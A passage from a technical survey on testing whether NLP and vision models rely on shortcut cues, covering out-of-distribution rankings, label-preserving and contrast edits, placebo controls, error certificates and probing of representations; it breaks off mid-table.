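In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared how well five out-of-distribution datasets reveal models' reliance on shortcuts. They took ten models trained on SQuAD, including five of the most downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They ranked the models by accuracy on each dataset and by reliance on five cues. They measured reliance with Mikula and colleagues' method, but expressed the drop between groups as a percentage of the model's accuracy.

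They compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ten models form 45 pairs. A correlation of 1 means the rankings agree on every pair, and 0 means they disagree as often as they agree.

| Dataset used for the ranking | Correlation with average reliance | Pairs in opposite order | Average reliance after training on this dataset |
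|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 4 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 5 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 5 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (ordinary test) | 0.70 | 6 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 20 | 3.2% |

(The paper also prints 0.87 for TriviaQA, but its published ranks give 0.81.)

Ranking models by NaturalQuestions score is nearly useless for finding those that rely least on shortcuts, and SearchQA is not much better. The ordinary test set does better than both. TriviaQA is the best proxy, but it puts only two fewer pairs of models in the wrong order than the ordinary test set does. For word distance alone, testing on other datasets added little information, since the ordinary test set's correlation is 0.81, compared with 0.82 for AdversarialQA and 0.78 for TriviaQA.

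The choice of dataset also affects which model ranks first. T5-Large was the most accurate model on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions. Štefánik and colleagues report that choosing a model by its accuracy on these datasets could mean 23% more dependence on shortcuts than choosing the least dependent model. Their averages for the two models, 4.65% and 3.61%, give a difference of about 29%. But T5-Large may not have been a bad choice, because more than three-quarters of that difference comes from answer length, the cue on which people also have a large gap, and T5-Large relied less on word distance than any of the other nine models.

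The last column of the table doesn't fit well with the idea that shared biases explain misleading scores. A model trained on TriviaQA relied on SQuAD's cues almost five times as much as one trained on SQuAD, yet TriviaQA was the best dataset for ranking models. Training on NaturalQuestions produced no more reliance than training on SQuAD, but NaturalQuestions was the worst for ranking. Štefánik and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that formatting matters more. SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections, and those in NaturalQuestions contain references, so scores on these datasets may largely measure how well a model handles unfamiliar formatting. If they are right, formatting could also explain why confidence regularization's gain and LearnedMixin's loss were both largest on NaturalQuestions.

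Even TriviaQA's correlation of 0.81 does not make it a good test of debiasing. The ten models differ in size and pretraining, and stronger models tend to do better on every kind of question. Mikula and colleagues also found that pretrained models with less bias usually had higher out-of-distribution scores. But when they applied different debiasing methods to the same model, which is the comparison that matters for a claim about debiasing, less bias and higher scores no longer went together.

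Benchmarks made specifically for spurious correlations can disagree too. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compares published results for 22 methods. The best method on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading cue to the type of bird, was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. The paper also measures how much of each benchmark's difficulty comes from the cue, by testing whether a reweighted model predicts the worst group's labels better than an ordinary model. The reweighted model did better on Waterbirds but not on NICO++, so a high score on NICO++ probably reflects something other than resistance to the cue.

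Bell and colleagues argue that benchmarks should rank methods similarly if their cues cause a similar amount of difficulty. The version of MNLI they tested did not meet this standard, so a method's rank on it is a poor guide to its performance on other benchmarks.

### When a smaller gap is not an improvement

As Mikula and colleagues point out, a model can reduce its Prediction bias just by getting worse on the easier group. With LearnedMixin, for example, the measured gap for keyword similarity fell from 2.6 points to zero, but accuracy on the harder group also fell, from 75.4% to 72.3%. If the model had only stopped following a misleading cue, it should have done at least as well on the harder group as before.

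A stricter test requires the gap to shrink without accuracy on the harder group falling by more than 0.1 points. Seven of the 18 combinations of method and cue in the first table pass. Three of the seven concern answer length, where ordinary BERT's gap was already smaller than people's. In the other four, Prediction bias fell by 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 points. With one training run each, none of these is convincing evidence that a method reduced reliance on its target bias.

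The human baseline is useful for spotting a cue like answer length, but it isn't always conclusive. Sentence structures that are rare in the training data, like some of those in HANS, can be hard for a model but easy for people, so the model's gap may be larger than people's even if the model ignores the cue. The baseline also requires several human answers to each question, which many datasets don't have.

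Another limit is that someone has to think of the cue before writing a heuristic for it. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) automated this step for visual question answering. Their program listed the words in each training question and the objects that a detector found in the image, then searched for combinations that often occurred with a particular answer. It found about 1.12 million rules, about 90% of which combined words with objects. One rule predicts "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It was right for 98% of the 667 training examples it matched.

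They then collected the validation questions on which such rules give the wrong answer. One asks what sport the field in the background is for, and the answer is soccer, although the picture also shows a racket. Existing debiasing methods often lowered accuracy on the full validation set without significantly improving it on these questions. Unlike VQA-CP, this test doesn't require retraining. But it can find only cues that consist of particular words and objects being present, so it would miss a cue like word distance.

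*OODSelect*, a method from *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), works without a description of the cue. It searches an out-of-distribution dataset for groups of examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy are no longer more accurate. A good overall score can hide such groups. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers separated out the examples that models most often got wrong, to avoid confusing spurious correlations with hard examples. Someone still has to examine the groups to identify the cue responsible.

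No matter how a tester finds the cue, the two groups contain different questions, which may differ in ways unrelated to the cue. Matching the groups on length, topic or question type removes some of these differences, but a tester can match only on features they have thought to measure. Changing the cue within a single question avoids the need to compare groups.

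## Change only the cue and see whether the answer changes

An edit test compares a model's answers to two versions of the same example, one with the cue and one without it. If the edit changes nothing else that matters, a different answer means that the cue affected the original one. The test also catches opposite effects on different inputs, which can cancel out in a split gap because that measure compares two groups of examples.

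### Edits that keep the label and edits that change it

A model can pass every test that uses label-preserving edits by always giving the same answer. Contrast sets, which Matt Gardner and colleagues introduced in 2020, catch this failure because they contain small edits that change the correct label, so the model has to change its answer.

The garden example from earlier shows why a tester needs both kinds of edit. The premise is always "Children are playing in the garden".

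| Hypothesis | Correct label | Always answers "contradiction" | Follows negation | Uses the task feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "Nobody is in the garden" | contradiction | contradiction | contradiction | contradiction |
| Label-preserving edit: "The garden is empty" | contradiction | contradiction | entailment | contradiction |
| Contrast edit: "Somebody is in the garden" | entailment | contradiction | entailment | entailment |

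The model that relies on negation passes the contrast edit because replacing "nobody" both removed the cue and changed the label. Only the label-preserving edit reveals this reliance. A simple way to combine the two edits is to count an example as passed only if the model answers the original and both edited versions correctly.

Edits that change the label can expose a very strong shortcut. Alavi's ordinarily trained network for classifying cats and dogs was right on 99.2% of test images with the same four artificial shortcuts as the training data. When cats were swapped for dogs and dogs for cats, but the shortcuts stayed the same, it classified none of the images correctly.

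### How UNMASK tests a cue

Ravuru and Srivastava's system, UNMASK, uses label-preserving edits and automates the whole process, from finding possible cues to testing whether a model depends on them:

1. Propose cues. GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. One such rule returns true when the premise and hypothesis share more than two words.
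2. Filter them statistically. The program runs every rule on 5,000 training examples. It uses 70% of these to look for associations between rules and labels, and the other 30% to check that the associations hold up. It then keeps the ten best rules.
3. Screen the model. The program looks at examples where the cue is present but the correct label is not the one it suggests. A rule passes if the model gives the suggested label more often on these examples than when the cue is absent.
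4. Edit the examples. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue while keeping the label. The rule's own code checks that the cue is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new version without knowing what the label should be. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.

For each accepted edit, the program computes the shift in the probability of the label *k* that the cue suggests:

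shift = *p*(*k* | edited example) − *p*(*k* | original example)

A cue counts as confirmed if the probability falls by more than three points on average and the fall is statistically significant. Unlike a flip rate, this measure detects changes too small to alter the answer. A full run on MNLI began with 625 candidate rules and cost about $10 in language model use.

### What the edits confirmed

The edits confirmed nine of the ten MNLI cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same cues confirmed in all three training runs. The table shows half of the cues. The odds ratio measures how strongly a cue predicts its label in the data, where 1 means no association.

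| Cue | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average shift for BERT | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 points | both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 points | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 points | both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 points | BERT |
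| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 points | neither |

The screen had flagged all ten cues for both models, but for RoBERTa the edits did not confirm four of them. The screen is a kind of split, since it compares different examples. One possible reason for the disagreement is that examples that combine such a cue with an unusual label are harder.

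A model may still rely on a cue that the test fails to confirm. Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last cue in the table, which has by far the strongest association with its label, as evidence that a model need not use a strong correlation. But its average shift for BERT was almost as large as the shift for negation, and with only 27 edited pairs, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. RoBERTa's results on the three cues confirmed only for BERT come from 47 to 78 pairs each, so RoBERTa could still rely weakly on those cues.

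Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the test on BERT models trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. The rules it found were mostly lists of words such as "terrible" and "excellent". The edits confirmed none of the five cues with enough examples in the SST-2 dataset and none of the eight in IMDB. The average shift was below one point in both. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because such words express the sentiment the model is supposed to detect.

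The result shows that the procedure doesn't confirm every strong correlation, but a sentiment model surely uses the word "terrible". A rewritten review has to stay negative, and the IMDB reviews average more than 200 words, so the model can give the same answer from the other negative wording that remains. This is the problem of redundant cues again, although here the cues are legitimate.

### Testing the debiased models again

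Ravuru and Srivastava then debiased both models against the confirmed cues. BERT gained the most on HANS, rising 12.58 points from 52.4% to 65.0%, when trained with a version of product of experts that also reweights the examples to balance each cue across the labels. RoBERTa gained 4.1 points with the same method, reaching 78.6%. BERT's average accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS rose from 5% to 37%, so it still got most of those pairs wrong.

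They repeated the edits on some of the debiased BERT models, but not on the one with the largest gain. Plain product of experts, which scored 63.8% on HANS, reduced the average size of the shift by 52%, though this varied widely between training runs. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the model's last layer on balanced data, reduced it by 62%. But DFR did not make BERT more robust, and it lowered the model's MNLI score by 3.4 points.

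One possible explanation is that DFR made the model less confident in general. If a model's probabilities are closer to an even split, removing a cue will shift them less, even if the model depends on the cue as much as before. Reporting the flip rate as well would help detect this.

For a debiased model, the signed shift is more informative than the absolute shift, because it can show whether debiasing taught the model to answer against the cue. If debiasing did this, removing the cue would raise the probability of the label the cue suggests, and UNMASK excludes any cue with that effect. The reductions of 52% and 62% are based on absolute sizes, so they could also hide a change of direction.

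The gain on HANS is weak evidence of which cue the debiasing addressed, because most of it did not depend on finding the cue that HANS was built to test. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated product of experts with a list of single words in place of UNMASK's rules. Such a list can't describe overlap between two sentences, but BERT's score on HANS still rose to 60.5%. This score comes from a single training run, so the comparison with 63.8% is rough.

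Alavi also measured BERT both ways, using HANS and a flip rate averaged over 12 kinds of label-preserving rewrite.

| Training | HANS accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.0% | 10.9% |
| Product of experts, with a bias-only model built for the HANS cues | 69.8% | 11.8% |
| Short training on selected kinds of rewrite | 57.2% | 8.6% |
| Longer training on all 12 kinds | 64.7% | 8.8% |

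Product of experts had by far the best HANS score, but its flip rate was slightly higher than ordinary training's. The short training on rewrites lowered both the flip rate and the HANS score.

Only two of the 12 kinds of rewrite changed the word overlap. Others changed names, formatting or style. At most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites resembled the difficult HANS pairs, which have complete overlap but no entailment. The result therefore doesn't mean that product of experts failed to reduce reliance on word overlap. An average over many kinds of edit is weak evidence about one target bias, so a paper should report the flip rate for that bias separately.

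### When an edit does the wrong thing

Edit tests depend on the quality of the edits. If an edit accidentally changes the correct label, the test will count a model that correctly changes its answer as relying on the cue, and a model that wrongly keeps its old answer as robust.

A human reviewer checked 50 of UNMASK's accepted edits to MNLI pairs and found that 45 clearly preserved the pair's label. The other five were borderline, such as one that softened "never" to "rarely". The problem was much worse in Alavi's experiments with an image editor that follows written instructions. When told to change the background or some other cue, the editor altered the main object in at least three-quarters of the images. A vision-language model was supposed to reject such edits, but the object had changed in 39% to 81% of the edits it accepted, depending on the dataset. Restricting the editor to the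 area outside the object almost eliminated the problem.

An edit can also fail in the opposite way, by leaving the cue in place, which makes the model look less dependent on the cue than it is. After Alavi protected the main object, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the kind of background. Some of those edits weren't meant to change it, but in a separate trial of edits that were meant to change the background of bird photographs, only about half of the accepted ones did so as intended.

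One of Ravuru and Srivastava's examples of a successful edit has the same weakness. The original hypothesis says that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form, because "no one" knows how to build it. The edited version says that the temples "cannot" use it because the style is "unknown". UNMASK's list of negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot", so its code reports that the negation is gone. A model that treats "cannot" as a sign of contradiction would give the same answer, and the test would miss the model's reliance on negation.

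The same edit also deleted "all" twice from the premise and removed four listed cues at once. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that when cues are removed together, the shift overstates what each contributes. But removing them one at a time can make a redundant cue appear to have no effect.

### Placebo edits

Even a good edit may affect the model simply because it changes the wording, as the paraphrased medical exam questions showed. UNMASK compares the average shift with zero, and it edits examples whose correct label is the one the cue suggests. Any rewrite that makes the model less sure of the correct answer therefore looks like evidence that the model relies on the cue.

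This probably doesn't explain all of UNMASK's results. Both models received the same edited pairs, and RoBERTa's probabilities barely moved for three cues that affected BERT. The sentiment edits also had little effect. But a placebo edit of about the same size that leaves the cue unchanged would measure the problem directly.

Alavi's experiments show that a placebo has to be very similar to the change it is compared with. To find out whether a classifier used the background, he compared the effect of replacing it with the effect of slightly brightening or blurring the image. These small changes were a poor comparison, because the test still sometimes indicated a shortcut when the new background was of the same type, which leaves the cue unchanged. Across all the cues, this happened in 10 of 30 such checks.

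The test made this worse by using images on which the model was extremely confident or extremely unsure, since almost any large edit to such an image will make the model less confident or less unsure. Alavi then required each real edit to have a larger effect than a placebo of the same kind. In a rerun, the false alarms disappeared and all 34 real effects from the first round remained. He chose this comparison after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation on new data.

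Placebo edits made a bigger difference in text. Alavi's search for cues in MNLI had confirmed several, but for about half of them, a full paraphrase that left the suspected cue unchanged could account for the effect.

### Auditing the accepted edits

Most edit tests use a validator, a program that decides which edits to accept. Alavi checks the validator by auditing 50 accepted edits of each type. He then calculates a 95% upper confidence limit on the true share of bad edits, and discards the edit type if that limit is above 15%. The limit is 5.8% if none of the 50 edits are bad, and an edit type can pass with at most three bad edits.

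UNMASK's MNLI edits would meet that standard only if the five borderline cases don't count as bad. The audit also covered only five edits per cue, too few to tell whether the edits for any particular cue were reliable.

Bad edits do more damage when a debiasing method trains on them, because they pair the task feature with the wrong label. In Alavi's linear model, the classifier gets every group right as long as the share of bad edits is below:

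limit = (*p* − *q*) / (2*p* − 1), where *q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*R*))

Here *p* is the probability that the core feature points to the correct label, and *R* is the combined strength of the shortcuts that the edits don't randomize. If *p* is 0.95 and *R* is 2, then *q* is 0.88 and the limit is 7.7%. If the edits randomize another shortcut of strength 1, *R* falls to 1 and the limit rises to 24.3%.

The formula assumes that the classes are equally common, but only 21% of the birds in the photograph experiment were waterbirds. Alavi's original prediction of a 10% limit for edits to the background alone was too optimistic, since worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% with 5% bad edits. After seeing the results, he derived a version corrected for the imbalance, which gives a limit of 3%.

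### Turning the results into a bound

Alavi combines the flip rate and the audit into a certificate, an upper bound on a model's error after valid edits. It works for any kind of model. If a model gets an edited example wrong, either it also got the original wrong or its answer changed, so its error rate on edited examples can't exceed its error rate on the originals plus the flip rate.

The complication is that the tester observes the flip rate on all accepted edits, including bad ones. In the worst case, every changed answer came from a valid edit. If 60 answers change among 1,000 accepted edits and 100 of the edits are bad, the flip rate on the valid edits could be as high as 60 / 900, or 6.7%. Adding margins for sampling error gives the full bound:

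error ≤ *e* + *m*₁ + the largest value of (*r* + *m*₂) / (1 − *d*) over all edit types

In this formula, *e* is the error rate on ordinary labelled examples, *r* is the share of accepted edits that changed the answer, and *d* is the audit's upper limit on the share of bad edits. The margins depend on the sample sizes:

*m*₁ = √( ln(3/α) / 2*n*₁ ) and *m*₂ = √( ln(3τ/α) / 2*n*₂ )

The ordinary sample has *n*₁ examples. There are τ edit types, each with *n*₂ accepted edits, and α is the highest acceptable probability that the bound is wrong. The audit limit *d* uses a stricter confidence level here than in the 15% rule because all the parts of the bound have to hold at the same time.

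Suppose a model gets 15% of 2,000 ordinary examples wrong. A tester collects 2,000 accepted edits of each of two types and audits 50 of each type. With α at 0.05, *m*₁ is 3.2 points and *m*₂ is 3.46 points.

| Edit type | Answers changed | Bad edits in the audit | Upper limit on bad edits | Corrected flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce word overlap | 6% | 0 of 50 | 9.1% | (6 + 3.46) / 0.909 = 10.4% |
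| Remove negation | 5% | 5 of 50 | 24.6% | (5 + 3.46) / 0.754 = 11.2% |

The negation edits changed fewer answers, but they determine the bound because they did worse in the audit. The bound is 15 + 3.2 + 11.2 = 29.4%. With 95% confidence, the model's error rate is no higher than this on any mixture of original examples and valid edits of these two types. A model that always gives the same answer doesn't get a low bound, because its ordinary error rate is high.

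In Alavi's simulation, the bound held in all 200 repetitions, but it was loose. It averaged 48% with audits of 200 edits, while the true error in the worst case was 33%. For the bird photographs, the bounds were between 7.8% and 8.9%, and the measured error rates were below 2%.

The bound also depends on conditions that a tester can easily violate. The data and the audit must be new, because a sample that helped to choose the edits or train the model would make the result look too good. The validator must accept valid edits from a representative set of examples. In Alavi's simulations, the bound failed in 98% of repetitions when the validator rejected 90% of the valid edits that changed the model's answer, but it never failed when the validator rejected half of them.

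This could happen if the validator has the same bias as the model. Alavi's text validator was itself a natural language inference model. If such a validator relied on word overlap, it might mislabel a pair once the overlap was gone and reject the edit that would have exposed the model's bias. One of his image validators did share the bias under test. It was less accurate when a bird appeared against the wrong background.

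The bound covers only edits made one at a time. In the simulation, reversing either of two shortcuts alone changed at most 24% of the answers, but reversing both made the model wrong on every example where the core feature pointed to the correct label. To cover such combinations, a tester has to include the combined edit as a separate type.

### Biases that nobody has edited

An edit test covers only the cues that a person or program has identified. Automatic searches can find more, but which ones they find depends on how they represent a cue. UNMASK can find any cue that can be written as a line of code, including comparisons between two sentences. Its search recovered the known overlap and negation biases, and when Ravuru and Srivastava repeated it with another language model, eight of the ten cues were similar. They note that it can't find biases in topic or style that a line of code can't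 express.

Alavi's search compares examples the model got right with high confidence to those it got wrong or nearly wrong, and a language model summarizes the differences. On images, the search identified several planted shortcuts, including backgrounds and a watermark. On MNLI, it mainly confirmed differences in style, such as sentence complexity, and never confirmed word overlap or negation.

There was evidence for negation as a cue. In one run, "no" appeared in 46% of the hypotheses that the model confidently and correctly labelled as contradictions, but in only 4% of those that were difficult for it. The language model mostly described such evidence as a matter of style, and the few negation cues it proposed failed later checks. The search never proposed word overlap, because neither the summaries nor the word counts captured the relation between the premise and the hypothesis. Finding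 nothing in a search like this is therefore weak evidence that a model has no other biases.

Testers can also search for a cue without naming it first. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, point out that a model may not use the cue people label. Their method uses the representations of several models to divide each class into typical and unusual examples, then tests whether each division helps to correct the model they want to debias. This can produce groups for retraining, but a tester would still have to work out what the unusual examples have in common before editing that feature.

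Alavi proved that the same training data can fit two opposite accounts of which feature defines the task, so no search can guarantee a complete list of cues. A tester who replaces the grass behind a cow with sand and keeps the label "cow" has used knowledge from outside the dataset to decide that the label depends on the animal, not the ground.

That knowledge makes edits useful, but it applies only to the features they change. Model C from the constructed example does not use the target bias and follows another cue on half of its inputs. Edits to the target bias would change none of its answers, so its certificate would equal its ordinary error rate of 30%, apart from the sampling margins and the audit correction. But if the other cue stopped predicting the label, the model's error rate would rise to 50%.

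## Look inside the model

Splits and edits test a model using only its inputs and answers. Researchers can also examine its internal representations to see whether debiasing removed the bias from them. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found that debiasing usually made the bias easier for a simple classifier to read from the representations, even though most of the debiased models did better on challenge sets than ordinary ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that debiasing failed, because a model can encode a cue without using it and may even need the cue to answer correctly.

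### Probing and the compression score

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from a model's representation. To probe for word overlap, a tester runs sentence pairs through the model, records the representation of each pair, and, without changing the model, trains the probe to predict whether every word in the hypothesis occurs in the premise. If the probe does well on new pairs, the representation contains information about overlap.

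The probe's accuracy is a crude measure of how easy that information is to find. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, probed an older language model, ELMo, for parts of speech and for random tags, which a probe can only memorize word by word. On the model's lowest layer, the probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. Judged by accuracy alone, the model would seem to encode the random tags better.

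Voita and Titov instead measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. Without any pattern to exploit, each label in a two-label task costs one bit. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of *p*, the label costs −log₂ *p* bits, which is only 0.07 bits when *p* is 0.95. The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, however, and sending it would also cost bits. Online coding avoids that cost:

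1. The sender transmits the first small block of labels at full price.
2. The sender and receiver each train an identical probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses this probe to encode the next block, and the receiver uses the same probe to decode it.
4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue until no labels remain.

For *n* labels from *K* classes, with *t* labels in the first block, the total cost is:

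code length = *t* log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ)

The sum covers all labels after the first block, and *p*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ) is the probability that the current probe gives to the correct label. The compression score compares this cost with the cost of sending every label at full price:

compression = *n* log₂ *K* / code length

A compression of 1 means that the representations did not help, and a higher compression means that the information is easier to extract from them. The real parts of speech had a compression of 29.5 and the random tags 16.9, because the probe needed far more examples to learn the random tags.

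The table shows an invented example with 1,000 labels, half "overlap" and half "no overlap". For simplicity, each probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Model 1: probability and cost | Model 2: probability and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 0.50, 100 bits | 0.50, 100 bits |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 0.60, 73.7 bits | 0.80, 32.2 bits |
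| 201–400 | 200 labels | 0.75, 83.0 bits | 0.90, 30.4 bits |
| 401–1,000 | 400 labels | 0.95, 44.4 bits | 0.95, 44.4 bits |
| Total | | 301.1 bits | 207.0 bits |
| Compression | | 1,000 / 301.1 = 3.3 | 1,000 / 207.0 = 4.8 |

Both probes are equally good by the end, but model 2's probe reaches that level with fewer examples, so overlap is more extractable from model 2. The first block always takes 100 bits to encode, which limits compression in this example to 10. The score also depends on the number of labels and the size of the blocks, so comparisons between models are only meaningful on the same probing data.

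### Debiased models from which the bias is easier to read

Mendelson and Belinkov trained BERT on MNLI, SNLI and FEVER and probed for three biases. The overlap probe predicts whether all the hypothesis's words are in the premise, and the subsequence probe predicts whether those words also appear there in the same sequence. The negation probe predicts whether the hypothesis, or the claim in FEVER, contains any of 27 negative words. For each probe, Mendelson and Belinkov collected the examples with the cue and added an equal number without it. On MNLI, this gave 18,542 training examples for overlap and 126,232 for negation.

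They debiased the models using product of experts, confidence regularization and debiased focal loss. Debiased focal loss is example reweighting with the weight 1 − *b*(*y*) raised to a power γ, which adjusts the strength. The bias-only model was a classifier with hand-picked features, a BERT model trained on a small sample, or TinyBERT, which has 4.4 million parameters to BERT's 110 million. In some versions they trained the bias-only model together with the main model instead of beforehand. They trained every model with five random seeds.

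The table shows the average results for word overlap on MNLI. The last column is accuracy on the bias-opposed HANS pairs for the lexical-overlap heuristic.

| Model | Bias-only model | Compression | Probe accuracy | Bias-opposed HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | | 1.4 | 59.7% | |
| BERT before training on MNLI | | 1.9 | 77.4% | |
| Ordinary training | | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
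| Product of experts | TinyBERT | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% |
| Product of experts, trained together | hand-picked features | 4.0 | 91.7% | 65.3% |
| Confidence regularization | small sample | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
| Focal loss | TinyBERT | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Focal loss, trained together | TinyBERT | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |

The method in the last row raised accuracy on the bias-opposed pairs from 38.9% to 74.0%, but it also raised compression from 3.2 to 4.9. All eight debiased models, including three not shown, had higher compression than the ordinary one. The accuracy gains are less certain than they look, because the ordinary model's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 18.8 points. A model that had only become less likely to answer "entailment" would also do well on these pairs.

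Both overlap and subsequence also became more extractable as Mendelson and Belinkov increased the strength of one method by raising γ from 1 to 4. This is better evidence than a comparison between methods, because only one setting changed.

They also calculated the correlation between compression and improvement on the challenge set, separately for each bias and dataset. Six of the seven correlations were positive, ranging from 0.289 to 0.757, and the seventh, for negation on MNLI, was −0.257. Each is based on only six to eight models, and none is statistically significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.71 with eight models and 0.81 with six.

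Extractability and challenge-set accuracy did not rise together in every result. On SNLI, confidence regularization raised accuracy on the bias-opposed overlap pairs from 48.4% to 62.0%, while compression fell from 4.6 to 4.2. On FEVER, one version of product of experts gained six points on FEVER-Symmetric, with compression almost unchanged (2.97 to 3.00). One version of focal loss raised the compression for negation on SNLI from 3.48 to 5.13, but accuracy on a harder SNLI test set stayed at 80.5%.

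Most of the increase in compression was specific to the biases. Debiasing could also have made representations more informative in general, so Mendelson and Belinkov probed the MNLI models for nine other properties of sentences, such as the tense of the main verb. For these properties, the debiased models' average compression was only slightly higher than the ordinary model's (2.52 compared with 2.38 for tense).

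### Encoded is not the same as used

These results support Mendelson and Belinkov's conclusion that less biased predictions are poor evidence of unbiased representations, but they don't show that the debiased models still rely on the bias.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that a model can encode a property that is useless for its task. They kept only the MNLI pairs in which both sentences had a main verb in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the label. They trained one small network on these pairs and another on an equal number of ordinary pairs, then probed both for tense. The probe scored 82.8% on the first network and 82.9% on the second, where guessing would score 50%.

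Much of the information came from word vectors trained beforehand on other text. When the networks started from random vectors instead, the probe's scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, but there was still almost no difference between the network that could have used tense and the one that couldn't. In an artificial task, the researchers inserted a particular letter into half of the training strings at random. The probe could detect the letter well above chance, even though it was noise.

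BERT has far more pretraining than those networks. Before BERT was trained on any MNLI labels, a probe could detect complete word overlap 77.4% of the time. Low extractability is therefore more informative than high extractability, as Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy also suggest. If a good probe can't find a cue, the model is less likely to be using it, but the model may not use a cue that the probe finds easily.

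A model may also need the cue to correct for it. Suppose all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. One model answers "entailment" because of the overlap, another answers "non-entailment" because of it, as model B does in the constructed example, and a third responds to it by checking the word order more carefully. All three need information about overlap, but only the third uses it well.

This would explain why erasing overlap information hurt Joshi and colleagues' model on high-overlap pairs without entailment, the pairs that a debiased model should handle better. The debiasing losses give these pairs extra weight, so greater extractability could be a sign that the model has learned to treat them differently. Mendelson and Belinkov say that greater extractability is not necessarily bad.

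### A method that made the bias harder to read

*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model's challenge-set score can rise without bias becoming easier to extract from its representations. The paper's method, debiasing contrastive learning, adds a loss term that pulls together the representations of examples with the same label and pushes apart those of examples with different labels.

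The method targets the bias through its choice of examples. It pulls each example towards others with the same label that a bias-only model confidently gets wrong, choosing those least similar to the example. It pushes the example away from the one with a different label that is most similar to it according to the bias-only model. For instance, an entailed pair with complete word overlap might move away from a non-entailed pair with complete overlap, so that overlap no longer keeps the two close together.

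| Training on MNLI | Overlap compression | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on all of HANS | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.29 | 88.8% | 61.2% | 84.2% |
| Example reweighting | 3.68 | 90.4% | 66.2% | 82.6% |
| Product of experts | 3.68 | 92.4% | 67.3% | 81.6% |
| Confidence regularization | 4.34 | 93.3% | 64.9% | 84.2% |
| Debiasing contrastive learning | 2.79 | 85.4% | 68.3% | 84.2% |

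The new method also lowered the compression for subsequence and negation on MNLI, and for every bias probed on SNLI and FEVER. Product of experts and the new method differ by only one point on HANS, but product of experts made overlap more extractable than ordinary training did, while the new method made it less extractable. A tester could not detect this difference from the HANS scores alone.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that their method learns the features the task requires. Their evidence does not establish this, because they did not test whether the model's answers depended on overlap. The reduction was also partial, since the probe still detected overlap 85% of the time.

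Extractability can also depend on details of the training. On SNLI, confidence regularization lowered the compression for overlap in Mendelson and Belinkov's experiment but raised it from 4.39 to 5.20 in Lyu and colleagues'. The first experiment used a bias-only model trained on a small sample and the second used TinyBERT, which may explain the difference. A paper's claim about extractability therefore may not hold for other models trained with the same loss.

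### Removing a property and watching the predictions

To find out whether a model uses what it encodes, a tester can remove the information and see what happens to the predictions. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed a test of this kind. A linear probe for a property identifies a direction in the representation, a weighted combination of its numbers that predicts the property. If **h** is the representation and **w** is that direction, scaled to length 1, the representation without it is:

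**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **w**) **w**

For example, if **h** = (3, 4) and **w** = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Removing one direction is rarely enough, because another may predict the same property. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on what remained, removed its directions, and repeated this until no linear probe did much better than always guessing the most common answer.

Any change to a representation can harm a model, so the first control was to remove the same number of random directions and compare the results. The second control was to give the model the correct value of the removed property and retrain its output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing that property probably caused the damage.

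They applied the test to BERT's ability to predict words. The table shows the results for the easier version of the task, in which the sentence still contains the word BERT has to predict.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy, intact | After removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
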